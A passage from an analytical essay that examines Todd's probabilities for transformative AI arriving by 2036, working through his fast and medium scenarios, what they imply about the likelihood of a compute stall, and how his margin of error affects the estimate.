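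In the medium scenario, transformative systems have not arrived by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but developers are close enough to build an automated coder in the early 2030s. The remaining 30 per cent includes a long scenario, in which AI stays poor at ill-defined work and the economy cannot supply enough compute for transformative systems any time soon. Todd therefore links limited compute with limited capability, rather than treating a stall as an independent event.

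Todd's split leaves a 60 per cent chance that the fast scenario does not happen. In that case, it implies a 50 per cent chance of TAI before 2036, even after progress has begun to slow. This limits how likely a decisive stall can be. If the chance of TAI is 5 per cent with a stall and 70 per cent without one, a stall must be about 31 per cent likely for the average to be 50 per cent. Even if TAI were certain without a stall, the stall could be at most about 53 per cent likely.

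Todd gives a margin of error of 25 percentage points. Even if the fast scenario's probability were that much lower, it would still be 15 per cent, so his forecast for TAI by 2036 would stay above ten per cent whatever happened to compute in the 2030s. The medium scenario may be somewhat generous, because Todd says the step from an automated coder to AI that outperforms experts could take three to ten years, and some of those cases might end after 2036. If half of them did, the chance of TAI by 2036 would be 25 per cent, given that the fast scenario had failed.
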